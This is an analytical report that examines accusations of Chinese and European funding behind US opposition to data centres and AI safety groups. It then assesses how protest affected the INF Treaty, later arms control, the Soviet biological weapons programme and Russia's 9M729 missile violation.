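Prince George's County is the best evidence that the PSL made a difference. The local public radio station described the party as leading the fight, and the party trained residents to canvass and collected more than 20,000 signatures. The public was also sympathetic, since 71 percent of Americans told Gallup that March that they would oppose a data centre in their area. An American party winning a local dispute is ordinary politics unless Singham or Beijing directed it, and the institute has not shown that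 either did. According to Masley, the institute's second report calls the opposition "real and mostly homegrown".

### Money from Europe

Most of the foreign money cited in these accusations came from Europe. The American Energy Institute, a group that opposes climate campaigners, reported that 12 organisations fighting data centres had received more than $39 million from foreign donors, mainly Swiss, British and Danish. The Bitcoin Policy Institute cites more than $2 billion given by six foreign-linked funders to American advocacy groups in general.

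Masley found that donors had given most of this money over ten years or more, largely for climate and other progressive causes, and often before the data centre boom began. Some recipients later opposed data centres. The Bitcoin Policy Institute linked one donor, the Swiss-based Oak Foundation, to China, based partly on a $1 million grant in 2018 to make China's overseas construction programme less polluting.

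European money still raises a fair question about disclosure, because a foreign billionaire can influence American politics without working for any government. But the $2 billion is not evidence of Chinese influence, although Senator Tom Cotton cited it in a June letter about a network of foreign actors "led by the Chinese Communist Party".

### The Sanders panel and AI safety groups

Cotton also complained about a panel on the "existential threat" of AI that Senator Bernie Sanders held at the Capitol on 29 April 2026. Two of the four panelists were Chinese scholars, Zeng Yi and Xue Lan. Zeng is dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Xue is a counsellor to China's State Council and chairs an expert committee on AI governance at the science ministry.

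The Bitcoin Policy Institute calls the panel "the culmination of an influence campaign". Its evidence is that both men have appeared often in Chinese state media, that Xue has criticised American chip controls there, and that at the Capitol he called the AI race between the two countries "an inaccurate narrative". Neither man is independent of the Chinese state, but prominent academics in China can hardly avoid state media, and both men's standing abroad could explain why Sanders invited them. Zeng had already spoken at the UN Security Council, and Xue co-wrote a 2024 article in *Science* with the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

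The panel also had little to do with data centres, although Sanders had introduced a bill a month earlier to stop their construction. The bill would also ban exports of advanced computing hardware to countries without equivalent AI safeguards, which would include China. If the Chinese government had influenced the bill, it would surely have wanted the export ban removed.

The published accusations contain no evidence that China funded or directed an AI safety group. Anthropic, an American company, gave $20 million to Public First Action, a leading group that had raised $80 million by June (Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026)). Groups of its legal type generally don't have to name their donors, so outsiders can't rule out foreign contributions.

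The clearest foreign-agent accusation against an AI safety organisation was against a British research group and did not involve Chinese money. In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz asked the Justice Department to investigate the Centre for the Governance of AI for lobbying in Washington without registering as a foreign agent. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024) summarises his letter, in which he argued that European-style rules would set the United States back against China.

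Some commentators still apply the data centre evidence to safety advocates. *The campaign to kill American AI runs through San Francisco*, published by the website Garry's List, counts moratoriums, calls for a pause and crowded council meetings as parts of an "AI doomerism movement", then cites the Bitcoin Policy Institute on foreign funding. But ControlAI, which wants a global ban on superintelligence, says it does not support data centre moratoriums because they do nothing about the danger of extinction. Chinese state media also mocked the September calls for a slowdown, which would be odd if Beijing were promoting the campaign.

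### Federal investigations

The Foreign Agents Registration Act requires people who do political work in the United States on behalf of a foreign government, party or organisation to register with the Justice Department. Before data centres became a national issue, Republicans already wanted to know whether Singham's groups should have registered. In June 2025 the House Oversight Committee asked about his network in connection with riots in Los Angeles (*Letter to AG Bondi re Neville Singham*, 2025).

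In 2026 lawmakers added AI to their complaints. On 4 June the leaders of the House Energy and Commerce Committee wrote to the FBI director and two White House advisers about evidence that "strongly suggests foreign influence campaigns", and demanded a briefing within two weeks. On 10 June Cotton asked for a Justice Department investigation. In July, Gooden's *Letter to DOJ re AI Foreign Influence* (2026) cited OpenAI and the Bitcoin Policy Institute.

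By the end of June a federal grand jury in Manhattan had issued subpoenas for Singham's financial records. Schaper reported in *American Socialists' Billionaire Sugar Daddy Is Under DOJ Investigation* that the Justice Department had confirmed the investigation to the conservative Daily Wire. According to ADN Cuba's *DOJ reportedly investigating Neville Roy Singham's funding network*, prosecutors were reportedly looking for crimes such as money laundering and bank fraud, and had announced no charges at that point. If the bank records show payments from the Chinese state, the evidence on funding will be much stronger, but the records would not show how many votes on data centres his groups had changed.

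### What the accusation does to domestic critics

Richards argues that dissent becomes easier to dismiss once someone ties it to foreign influence. An official who believes protesters are serving China has a reason to ignore them, even if they are right about electricity bills. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum told an industry audience in May that the opposition was "not organic and local" and that some of it was "foreign-sourced dark money". Trump has said of the backlash that "a big part of it is China". People with a stake in AI have paid to spread this suspicion. According to Domino Theory's *Report alleges Chinese influence behind the AI data center pushback*, Wired found that Build American AI, a nonprofit linked to technology executives, was paying influencers to "stoke fears about China".

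An accuser may have little evidence, as in the case of Kevin O'Leary, a Canadian investor known from the television show *Shark Tank*. He leads the Stratos Project, a plan for a vast data centre complex near the Great Salt Lake in Utah. On 4 May 2026 the commissioners of Box Elder County approved it by a virtual vote, after leaving a public meeting where protesters were shouting at them. According to the complaint in *Alliance for a Better Utah v. O'Leary* (2026), O'Leary told Fox Business a week later that his investigators had found "two cells inside of Utah" working for the Chinese Communist Party.

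O'Leary named the Alliance for a Better Utah, a progressive advocacy group, and Elevate Strategies, a consultancy that helps Democratic candidates. He said that internet addresses and tax filings supported his claims, and that he had 90 pages of evidence. Brumfiel checked the Alliance's tax records and found revenue of about $200,000 in 2024, which was normal for the past decade. Those records can't rule out money that arrived later, but O'Leary never produced evidence of any. On 25 June he wrote that he had "no evidence" that China funded either group or the three people he had named. KSL's *Data center opponents sue Kevin O'Leary, Fox News* reports that Fox host Maria Bartiromo apologised on air the next day.

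The two groups and their founders sued O'Leary and Fox for defamation in July, claiming lost income and threats to their safety. Their lawyers say he retracted only after they sent him a legal demand, and his lawyer calls the lawsuit a "cash grab". The founders also say they played almost no part in organising the opposition. The Bitcoin Policy Institute's evidence for Utah concerns a different group, the PSL's Salt Lake chapter, which co-sponsored rallies later in May.

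The accusation did not save O'Leary's original plan. He halved the site to 20,000 acres under pressure in June, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *Kevin O'Leary claimed opposition to his Utah data center was fueled by Chinese money* (2026). The president of the state senate, one of the project's main supporters, lost his seat, as did two of the commissioners who had voted for it. Masley thinks that telling angry residents they were Chinese proxies made them angrier.

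## What the movements contributed to the INF Treaty and later arms control

Under the INF Treaty the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, so the authoritarian side accepted more restraint than the democratic one. But NATO deployed its missiles and then traded them away, instead of holding back first. Western protest probably affected the terms, because it gave NATO governments a reason to propose abolishing the missiles instead of limiting them. The protesters had also tried to stop the deployment, and if they had succeeded, the Soviet Union would have had much less reason to sign.

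### Where the zero option came from

Many NATO planners did not want the zero option, which would leave neither side with any of these missiles. *The zero option and NATO's dual-track decision* points out that a NATO report of September 1979 said arms control must be "a complement to, not a substitute for" new missiles. The article argues that the governments thought the missiles necessary but lacked the political will to rule out zero. They left open an outcome they considered very unlikely, and the INF Treaty brought it about eight years later.

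The West German government did most to turn this opening into a proposal. By 1981 protest had spread far into both parties of Schmidt's coalition. Geiger's *Controversies Over the Double Zero Option* describes how Schmidt and his foreign minister, Genscher, threatened to resign if their parties abandoned the dual-track decision. Meanwhile they pressed Washington, the other allies and Moscow to take up the zero option, hoping to draw support away from the protesters.

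Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defence who distrusted arms control, was the proposal's main advocate in Washington. Alexander Haig, the secretary of state, objected that Moscow would never accept it and that people would suspect a propaganda exercise. Perle did not see that as a drawback. Wittner reports that Perle's superior, Weinberger, hesitated at first because he feared Moscow would accept. Thomas Graham of the US arms control agency later called the offer "a formula for stalemate", and the presidential directive gave American negotiators no fallback position. In ADST's oral history *Paul Nitze and A Walk in the Woods* (2016), a diplomat recalled that the proposal looked like an attempt to sabotage the talks, because it traded missiles the United States had not yet deployed for Soviet ones already in place.

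Reagan gave a different reason. He later wrote that the proposal "sprang out of the realities of nuclear politics in Western Europe", where thousands were protesting. He announced it on 18 November 1981, timing it to reach a large European audience. That evening Richard Burt of the State Department told the British activist Mary Kaldor, with a chuckle, that the administration had got the idea from the protesters' banners, which rejected cruise missiles, Pershings and SS-20s.

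Burt was joking over a drink, and the West German government's lobbying is a more likely source of the zero option than the banners. But Schmidt was lobbying largely because of the protests, so they also influenced Washington indirectly. Geiger notes that many West German protesters nevertheless rejected the zero option because they expected the Soviet Union to refuse it and the talks to stall.

### Two years of stalemate

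The talks opened in Geneva on 30 November 1981 and stalled as predicted. *The Treaty on Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces* (Bohlen, Burns and colleagues, 2012), a history by former American officials, describes the main disagreements. Moscow wanted to include aircraft, leave out missiles based in Asia, and count British and French nuclear weapons on the American side. Its counter-offer would have limited each side to 300 medium-range missiles and aircraft in Europe by 1990. British and French weapons would have used up so much of the American share that NATO could not have deployed its new missiles.

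Protest made at least one American negotiator more flexible. Paul Nitze proposed his unauthorised "walk in the woods" compromise partly because he believed that NATO could not hold together or keep public support without some agreement. Both governments rejected the compromise, which would have allowed each side 75 launchers in Europe. Because an American cruise missile launcher carried four warheads and an SS-20 three, the United States would have had 300 warheads there and the Soviet Union 225. In exchange, NATO would have given up the faster Pershing II.

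Kohl's government also wanted Washington to look willing to compromise. In March 1983 Reagan proposed an interim agreement with an equal ceiling for both sides of between 50 and 450 warheads, according to the historian Stephan Kieninger. Zero remained the final goal. The Soviets rejected this proposal too. That autumn they offered to cut 572 of their own warheads if NATO deployed none, which would have left Moscow with a large force of SS-20s and the United States with no new missiles.

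Soviet negotiators walked out of the INF talks on 23 November 1983, just after the Bundestag had approved deployment, and Moscow also broke off the talks on strategic (long-range) weapons. The walkout made it harder to blame Washington alone for the deadlock. One Western participant told the broadcaster WGBH that protesters threw down their signs against the American missiles that day and that the walkout turned the peace movement against Soviet policy. This overstates the change, since Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament went on criticising NATO and gaining members.

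### How Gorbachev came round to zero

The United States and the Soviet Union resumed arms talks in Geneva in March 1985, the month Gorbachev took power. They discussed medium-range missiles, strategic weapons and missile defence in parallel, and Moscow tried to link progress on each to progress on the others. Over the next two and a half years, Gorbachev gave up one Soviet demand after another.

| Date | Change in the Soviet position |
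|---|---|
| October 1985 | Gorbachev stops asking for compensation for British and French nuclear weapons |
| January 1986 | He proposes abolishing all nuclear weapons by 2000, starting with medium-range missiles in Europe and half of all strategic weapons |
| October 1986 | At the Reykjavik summit he offers to remove all medium-range missiles from Europe and keep 100 warheads in Asia, as part of a package with limits on missile defence |
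| February 1987 | He separates the missile talks from missile defence |
| April 1987 | He offers to scrap shorter-range missiles too and to accept very thorough inspections |
| July 1987 | He gives up the last 100 warheads in Asia |

Savranskaya and Blanton's *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF* traces the Soviet abolition plan of January 1986 to Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the Soviet General Staff, rather than to Gorbachev's reformers. Akhromeyev's officers had been drafting it in secret since the spring of 1985. It would have removed American nuclear weapons from Europe and left the Soviet Union with its larger conventional forces. Many American officials dismissed it as propaganda, but Reagan welcomed it, according to the National Security Archive's *Soviet nuclear abolition proposal in January 1986 welcomed by Reagan* (2016). At Reykjavik he and Gorbachev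 came close to agreeing on enormous cuts, but Gorbachev insisted on confining work on Reagan's missile defence system to the laboratory, and Reagan refused.

In early February 1987, a group of prominent Americans, including the former secretaries of state Henry Kissinger and Cyrus Vance, visited Moscow. Members of the group told Akhromeyev that linking the three subjects would block any progress. The decision that made a treaty possible came after this visit. The National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019) summarises the memorandum of 25 February in which Yakovlev recommended separating the subjects.

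Yakovlev said surprisingly little about Soviet security. He argued mainly that the Iran-Contra scandal, over secret American arms sales to Iran, had weakened Reagan, so only a bold move could produce an agreement before Reagan left office. He added that the Soviet Union was about to resume nuclear testing, which would damage its image in Europe, and that a new initiative would help repair it. The Politburo agreed the next day. The foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, repeated the point about European opinion, and Gorbachev announced the decision on 28 February.

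The memorandum and the Politburo record are the best documentary evidence that Western opinion influenced a Soviet concession. But they concern the European public in general rather than the protest movement, which was much smaller by 1987. *The INF Treaty of 1987* (Gassert, Geiger and Wentker, 2021) reports that Soviet experts had also told Gorbachev that Reagan's missile defence system would not work in the foreseeable future. He therefore gave up less by dropping the condition than his predecessors would have in 1983.

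### The double-zero dispute in West Germany

In April 1987 Gorbachev offered to scrap missiles with ranges of 500 to 1,000 kilometres as well as those with ranges of 1,000 to 5,500 kilometres. This second "zero" caused more trouble in Bonn than in Washington. Genscher wanted both zeros, because the Soviet Union had far more shorter-range missiles than NATO and would have to destroy many more. Kohl wanted to reduce the shorter-range missiles without abolishing them.

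Kohl's party feared that a double zero would leave NATO mostly with nuclear weapons that could only hit targets in East or West Germany, and that the Warsaw Pact's larger conventional forces would count for more. But George Shultz, who had succeeded Haig, told the allies that if they refused the second zero, they would have to accept new shorter-range missiles of their own. The most likely choice was a Pershing II with one of its two stages removed.

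Kohl's government strongly wanted to avoid this, because it had assured voters for years that the Pershing II could not reach Moscow. If engineers could shorten the missile's range so easily, people would ask whether they could also lengthen it. Kohl complained to the Belgian prime minister, Wilfried Martens, that the United States was now repeating the peace movement's old argument that America's strategic weapons were enough to protect Europe. Margaret Thatcher also disliked the double zero but endorsed it in May, shortly before a British general election.

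NATO accepted the double zero in June 1987. Bohlen and colleagues write that the European governments did not want another domestic fight like the one over the Euromissiles. *Milestones*, a history published by the US State Department, calls European public opinion decisive in bringing them into line, though Gorbachev's popularity must account for some of that opinion. This is stronger evidence of a lasting effect than the 1983 marches, which failed to change the vote. Kohl then removed another obstacle in August by agreeing to scrap West Germany's own Pershing IAs.

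### What the treaty required

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987. It took effect on 1 June 1988 and gave both countries three years to destroy the missiles it covered, wherever they kept them. Gassert and colleagues list what each side eliminated.

| Range | Soviet Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 5,500 km | 889, of which 654 were SS-20s | 677 (234 Pershing IIs and 443 cruise missiles) |
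| 500 to 1,000 km | 957 (718 SS-12s and 239 SS-23s) | 169 (Pershing IAs) |
| Total | 1,846 | 846 |

These missiles made up only 3 or 4 percent of the two countries' nuclear arsenals. The treaty did not cover missiles launched from ships or aircraft, or British and French weapons, and it let each side keep the warheads it removed.

The treaty's inspections were much more thorough than those in any earlier agreement. Each country sent teams to the other's bases to check the declared numbers and watch the missiles' destruction, and stationed monitors outside a missile factory. The factory monitoring mattered because the first stage of the SS-20 was practically identical to that of the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that was built at the same Soviet factory and allowed by the treaty. The negotiators learned this only in the last weeks of the talks, and the discovery could have prevented an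 agreement. The Americans had demanded strict inspections for years, but by 1987 Gorbachev was offering more than Washington was ready to accept on its own territory.

### Why the Soviet Union accepted

Bohlen and colleagues give much of the credit for the INF Treaty to NATO's missile deployment. Soviet negotiators held out while they thought protesters might stop the missiles, and made their main concessions after the missiles arrived. The Pershing II worried them most. American experts put its range at 1,800 kilometres, but Soviet experts estimated about 2,400, enough to reach Moscow from West Germany. While preparing for the Reykjavik summit, Gorbachev told colleagues that the missile was like "a gun pressed to our temple". He had no Western audience to impress, so this is better evidence than most of what Soviet leaders wrote later. He also told the Politburo in July 1987 that giving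 up the SS-23 would strike a blow against the shortened Pershing that NATO was considering.

The main difficulty for the "peace through strength" account is timing. NATO armed, stood firm and got what it had asked for, which fits the account, but Moscow changed course only under Gorbachev, who faced the same missiles as his predecessors. Thomas Risse tested the account against the missile talks in a 1991 article in *International Security*. He concluded that the treaty depended on Gorbachev's new ideas about security and on a Western offer that owed a great deal to domestic pressure.

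Someone who credits the deployment could reply that the pressure grew gradually. NATO had deployed only half of the 108 Pershing IIs by the end of 1984, and the last arrived in the autumn of 1986, around the time of Reykjavik. Geiger's figures are consistent with this reply, but they don't explain why Gorbachev made his first concessions a year earlier. Wittner cites denials by Gorbachev and two of his senior officials that American military strength had intimidated them, but former Soviet leaders would hardly have admitted it.

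Wittner gives protest the main credit for the INF Treaty and for most nuclear arms control since 1945. The Nation's *The Peace Movement Won the INF Treaty*, by an American veteran of the movement, makes a narrower case. Weinberger had told Catholic bishops that serious negotiations would have to wait until the United States had rearmed, which he expected to take eight years. The talks began within a year of Reagan's inauguration, and Weinberger later acknowledged that demonstrations had put pressure on NATO ministers to start them. When the Soviet Union accepted the zero option, some American officials wanted to retreat from it, but Reagan overruled them. Abandoning a proposal he had defended in public for six years would have been embarrassing. He also disliked nuclear weapons, so he might have insisted on it without any protest.

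Bohlen and colleagues disagree, writing that the agitation "had little effect on the course of the negotiation". They are right that protesters did not make the United States accept Soviet terms. But they also write that protest helped prompt Nitze's compromise and that memories of the protests made European governments accept the double zero. Protest seems to have influenced what allied governments decided to offer more than it influenced the talks themselves.

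There is less evidence that protest persuaded Gorbachev that the West would reciprocate his concessions. Savranskaya and Blanton write that after meeting Reagan in Geneva in 1985, Gorbachev came to see him as a representative of American voters as well as of the arms industry. That may have made an agreement seem less risky, and Gorbachev's contacts with Western scientists and Social Democrats may have had the same effect. But he made several concessions before the West had reciprocated any of them, so he may have been willing to take that risk whatever he thought of Western opinion.

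Gorbachev's choices explain the timing best. Bohlen and colleagues think the talks might have gone entirely differently if Andropov or Chernenko had lived longer. Gorbachev could also build on a change in military thinking already well under way. Soviet war plans had assumed that troops would advance 150 kilometres a day, but General Staff studies in 1968 and 1972 found that they could not manage even 50 on a nuclear battlefield, and that radiation would kill most of them. The planners concluded that a nuclear war in Europe would cancel out their advantage in conventional forces. Since the SS-20 was designed for such a war, giving it up was easier to justify than one might expect given how many had been deployed.

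Economic decline explains the INF Treaty less well than it explains the 1988 troop cuts, because scrapping a few percent of the arsenal saved little money. But Gorbachev wanted calmer relations with the West while he reformed the economy, and a missile treaty was the quickest way to get them. Reagan also needed a success after Iran-Contra.

The explanations fit together better than their supporters suggest. Protest helps to explain why the United States had proposed that neither side keep any intermediate-range missiles, and deployment helps to explain why the Soviet Union wanted the American missiles gone. Neither explains why a Soviet leader agreed to destroy 1,000 more missiles than the United States did. That decision is hard to account for without Gorbachev.

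### Two things that might have happened instead

Without any protest, the Reagan administration would probably have begun negotiating later. Haig told a White House meeting in 1981 that "we wouldn't want a zero option even if we could have it", and the State Department would have had a better chance of winning that argument without the protests in Europe. If it had won, the opening offer would have been equal limits, which was NATO's original idea.

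Without protesters who might stop the missiles, Soviet leaders might have responded to such an offer sooner. The result could have been a treaty in the mid-1980s that left both sides with some missiles, as in Nitze's plan. Bohlen and colleagues doubt that Moscow would have signed a treaty that accepted American missiles in Europe. But they also report that Soviet officials hinted in 1986 that they might accept 100 warheads on each side if the American ones were on cruise missiles. So a more limited treaty seems quite possible without the protests, but a treaty that abolished the missiles seems less likely, unless Reagan had decided to seek that on his own.

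The second possibility is that the protesters had stopped the deployment, in which case the effect would have depended largely on which countries refused the missiles. Dutch and Belgian refusals would have removed 96 of the 572 missiles, and the rest could still have given Moscow a reason to bargain. A West German refusal would have removed every Pershing II and might have led Italy to reconsider hosting its missiles.

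Gorbachev might still have withdrawn some SS-20s, since he also stopped nuclear tests and cut troops without a matching American promise. But Akhromeyev's officers had designed their plan to get rid of American missiles, and many in the military already resented losing the SS-23. They would have had much stronger grounds to object if the United States had nothing to destroy. The Soviet Union would also have had no obvious reason to admit American inspectors to one of its factories. The one-sided constraint claim would describe this outcome fairly well, at least until Gorbachev chose to act.

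### Putting numbers on protest

Charlie Harrison (2023) estimated that protest had 20 to 40 percent influence on Reagan's "move towards a 'nuclear freeze'" and 5 to 15 percent influence on the treaties that followed. The estimates come from *Efficacy of AI Activism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum written for people considering protests against AI.

Harrison defines influence as the probability of an event given the protests minus its probability without them. An influence of 10 percent therefore means that protest raised the chance of a treaty by ten percentage points, not that it caused a tenth of the treaty. This figure is hard to interpret because Harrison gives no starting probabilities. If the chance rose from 5 to 15 percent, protest tripled it, but if it rose from 85 to 95 percent, a treaty was very likely even without protest.

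The two ranges are at least compatible. If protest affected the treaties only by changing Reagan's policy, they imply that this change raised the chance of a treaty by roughly 25 to 40 percentage points (5 divided by 20 percent, and 15 divided by 40 percent). This calculation leaves out every other route, including European governments' acceptance of the double zero and any effect on Gorbachev.

The bigger problem is that Harrison estimated these numbers by judgement, after reading some of the literature and spending two to four hours on each case. The evidence for the freeze is a single paragraph that cites the petitions and referendums, the change in Reagan's language, and his 1983 remark to Shultz that if arms control remained a heated issue, he might go to see Andropov and propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. The remark is good evidence that public pressure was on Reagan's mind. But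 the paragraph leaves out the Euromissile deployment, the West German lobbying and Gorbachev's change of policy, any of which could lower the estimate. It also doesn't define the event very clearly, since Reagan opposed the freeze throughout.

Harrison warns that the case studies are shallow, asks experts for corrections and discloses having taken part in AI protests. The cases may also overstate the effect of protest, because Harrison was looking for technologies that people had managed to restrain. A careful reader could reasonably put protest's influence on the INF Treaty at 5 percent or at 30 percent. The ranges are useful only as a record of one person's judgement after a few hours' reading.

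### Strategic weapons and nuclear testing

The freeze campaign was mainly about strategic weapons, so the talks that led to the START I treaty were closer to its demands than the INF talks were. Reagan proposed the START talks in May 1982, as the freeze was winning support in Congress, and they opened less than three weeks after the huge June rally in New York. He had long said he preferred cutting strategic weapons to capping them, but the campaign gave him a strong reason to say so then.

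The START talks produced no agreement while the freeze campaign was at its height. Gorbachev hoped to sign a treaty in 1988, before Reagan left office, that would halve strategic weapons, but the two sides still disagreed about missile defence. He and President George H. W. Bush finally signed START I on 31 July 1991, after the freeze campaign had lost most of its public support. The INF Treaty helped by providing a tested model for inspections. Any contribution protest made to START I therefore came largely through the INF Treaty, and is even harder to estimate than its contribution to that treaty. Bush, campaigning for re-election in 1992, boasted that his side had not listened to "the nuclear freeze crowd".

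Protest had a clearer effect on nuclear testing, and the best example is Soviet. In 1989 the Kazakh poet Olzhas Suleimenov founded the Nevada-Semipalatinsk movement against the tests in Kazakhstan. Harrison reports that it forced the authorities to cancel 11 of the 18 tests planned for that year. The test site closed two years later, and Kazakhstan's president, Nursultan Nazarbayev, acknowledged that the protests were a key reason. Moscow's tiny Trust Group had achieved nothing comparable a few years before. By 1989 Gorbachev had allowed far more public criticism, and Kazakh officials had their own reasons to side with local people against the central government. The case is an exception to Evangelista's finding that campaigners lost influence as the Soviet system opened up.

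Gorbachev announced another halt to testing in October 1991, and France suspended its tests the following April. In the autumn of 1992 the US Congress passed a nine-month moratorium. Bush disliked it but signed it because it was part of a spending bill he wanted, and President Bill Clinton later extended it. American campaigners had lobbied for a halt for years, and the House had already voted for one in 1986. But the collapse of the Soviet Union had removed the main reason for designing new warheads, so Congress might well have acted without the campaigners.

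China did not join the moratorium and kept testing while the United States, Russia and Britain held back, which largely fits the one-sided constraint claim. By then the United States had conducted more than 1,000 tests and China fewer than 50, so the Americans gave up relatively little by pausing. China conducted its last test in July 1996 and signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty two months later.

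## Restraints that one side broke or left

The Soviet Union signed a ban on biological weapons in 1972 while secretly building the largest biological weapons programme in the world. This is the strongest case for the claim that restraints bind one side more than the other. Russia later broke the INF Treaty, and it never joined the ban on anti-personnel landmines that most of its European neighbours accepted. But it is hard to show that Moscow gained much from breaking the first two agreements, and the United States has also left or refused agreements that its rivals accepted.

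| Agreement | Who broke it, left it or stayed out | What the restrained side gave up | How outsiders found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons ban, 1972 | The Soviet Union broke it | An arsenal that Washington thought had little military use | An anthrax leak in 1979 and a defector in 1989 |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Russia broke it, then the United States left in 2019 | Medium-range missiles on land, but not at sea or in the air | American intelligence, from about 2008 |
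| Landmine ban, 1997 | Russia, China and the United States stayed out; five of Russia's neighbours left in 2025 and 2026 | Mines that slow down infantry | Nobody hid it |

### Nixon's renunciation

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme without asking Moscow for anything in return. Scientists had been pressing for this. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson helped organise a petition to Nixon's predecessor, Lyndon Johnson, and wrote policy papers that circulated privately. The Meselson CBW Archive's *Nixon Biological Weapons Decision 1969* lists these papers beside government memoranda. One, from January 1970, dealt with toxins, the poisons that living things produce. Nixon renounced toxin weapons the next month.

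The public was also uneasy. In 1968 a nerve gas test in Utah went wrong and killed about 3,000 sheep. Representative Richard McCarthy then asked whether the United States planned to respond to a germ attack with germ weapons, according to a chronology by CBW Events. *Biological warfare*, a book review in Issues in Science and Technology, doubts that the sheep influenced Nixon, because a chemical weapon killed them. They could still have influenced him, since the government reviewed chemical and biological weapons together in 1969. The book review's own explanation is also plausible. American planners feared that poorer countries would acquire germ weapons as a cheap substitute for nuclear ones, so the United States had an interest in discouraging everyone from building them.

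Critics can reasonably say that Nixon gave up biological weapons he could easily do without. Secret field trials had shown that they could kill on a huge scale, but the government still concluded that they "lacked military usefulness", as Zilinskas (2016) notes in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*. The United States kept its nuclear arsenal and its stocks of lethal chemical weapons. Scientists and protesters got a democracy to give up, on its own, weapons that its planners saw little reason to keep, so the case is weaker evidence of what they could have achieved against a weapon the generals wanted.

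### The secret Soviet programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons but did not provide for inspections. A government that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

By then Soviet leaders had approved a new and much larger programme, at some point between 1969 and 1971. The official documents are still secret, so Zilinskas relies mostly on interviews with scientists who worked in the programme's civilian branch and did not take part in top-level decisions. Many of them mainly credited Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo. Soviet biology was far behind because Stalin and Khrushchev had suppressed genetics, and Ovchinnikov apparently saw weapons as the quickest way to get money for it. He supposedly said that nobody would pay for ten new drugs, but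 "offer one weapon and you'll get full support".

Velikhov used his access to Gorbachev in the 1980s to bring in American seismologists. Ovchinnikov had used the same kind of access under Brezhnev to start a weapons programme, which outsiders could not object to because they did not know about it. The theory that a few trusted scientists can quickly change a closed state's policy therefore applies to starting weapons programmes as well as to cooperating with rivals.

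Nixon's decision may briefly have helped opponents of the Soviet programme. In the late 1960s some Soviet officers wanted to drop biological weapons, which seemed unproductive and unnecessary given nuclear weapons. General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the military side of the programme, had to persuade them to keep the weapons. Zilinskas thinks he probably told them that the Americans had lied and moved the work to companies and universities. KGB officers told the programme's scientists that the American work was continuing. The Soviet health minister visited former American weapons laboratories in August 1972 and complained that the visit was superficial.

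American openness also misled Soviet readers. In 1970 a US Army journal ran a lead article called "Ethnic Weapons", about hypothetical agents that would harm only some races. A Soviet military journal was unlikely to print such an article without official approval, so Soviet officers probably took it as a sign of American plans.

There is little evidence that Moscow built the programme to exploit American restraint, since its leaders either didn't believe in that restraint or found it convenient not to. The Soviet military usually copied American weapons, so a continuing American programme would have given Smirnov an even better argument for a Soviet one. Nixon's restraint didn't stop the Soviet programme, but it probably didn't cause it either.

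### How large it was and what it was worth

Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian institutes. By 1987, the Soviet Union could make 200 kilograms of an especially deadly plague strain every week, according to The Guardian's 2001 obituary of Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the institutes. The agents spoiled quickly, so the institutes apparently made only enough for testing. Other scientists spent years trying to combine genes from different organisms in a single virus, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*.

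The first public sign came in 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed dozens of people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Meselson found that explanation plausible in the 1980s, but he later led the team that disproved it. The accident exposed a problem at one plant but not the size of the programme. Pasechnik defected to Britain in 1989 and revealed an effort ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists. A second senior scientist, Ken Alibek, defected in 1992, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation the same year.

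The Soviet Union cheated on the ban on biological weapons for about twenty years, but it is hard to find anything it gained. A weapon that nobody knows about cannot deter an enemy or win a concession. The programme was so secret that Soviet military planners never mentioned biological weapons in a large set of interviews conducted between 1990 and 1993.

Zilinskas's interviewees guessed that the Soviet military would have used smallpox or plague against Americans who had survived a nuclear exchange, and other agents against ports, airfields or China. NATO was badly prepared for such attacks, so the weapons would have given the Soviet Union an advantage in a war that had already destroyed both sides, but almost none otherwise. Keeping the American programme would not have protected anyone from Soviet germs. Vaccines and protective equipment would have helped, and the convention allowed both.

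Inspectors able to visit any site at short notice would probably have found the big production plants. Violations in laboratories would have been harder to detect, because Soviet institutes often did offensive and defensive research side by side, and a scientist who makes an anthrax vaccine has a good reason to keep anthrax. Inspections might also have given sceptics in Moscow better evidence that the American programme had ended.

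### The missile that broke the INF Treaty

By the 2000s no mass movement was defending the INF Treaty. Governments kept it going with support from arms-control experts. Bohlen and colleagues report that between 2005 and 2007 senior Russian officials suggested leaving the treaty unless other countries also gave up the missiles it banned.

Russia had probably already begun work on a banned one, the 9M729 cruise missile. Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019) sets out how the American director of national intelligence, Daniel Coats, said Russia had disguised the tests:

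1. Russia fired the missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher on land. The treaty allowed this for a missile that would go on ships or aircraft.
2. It then fired the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher, which the treaty also allowed.
3. Together, the tests gave Russia a mobile land-based missile with a forbidden range.

American officials noticed suspicious activity by 2008, raised it with Russia in 2013 and accused Russia publicly in July 2014. Russia evidently deployed the missile in December 2016. It denied the accusation, and said in 2018 that the missile had flown less than 480 kilometres in a test at maximum range.

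Some independent experts were cautious at first. Podvig told The Moscow Times in 2017 that he was fairly confident Russia had not committed a "blatant, deliberate violation". The tests Coats described the following year are hard to read as an innocent mistake. The public still has to take the range on trust, because the United States did not release the underlying data.

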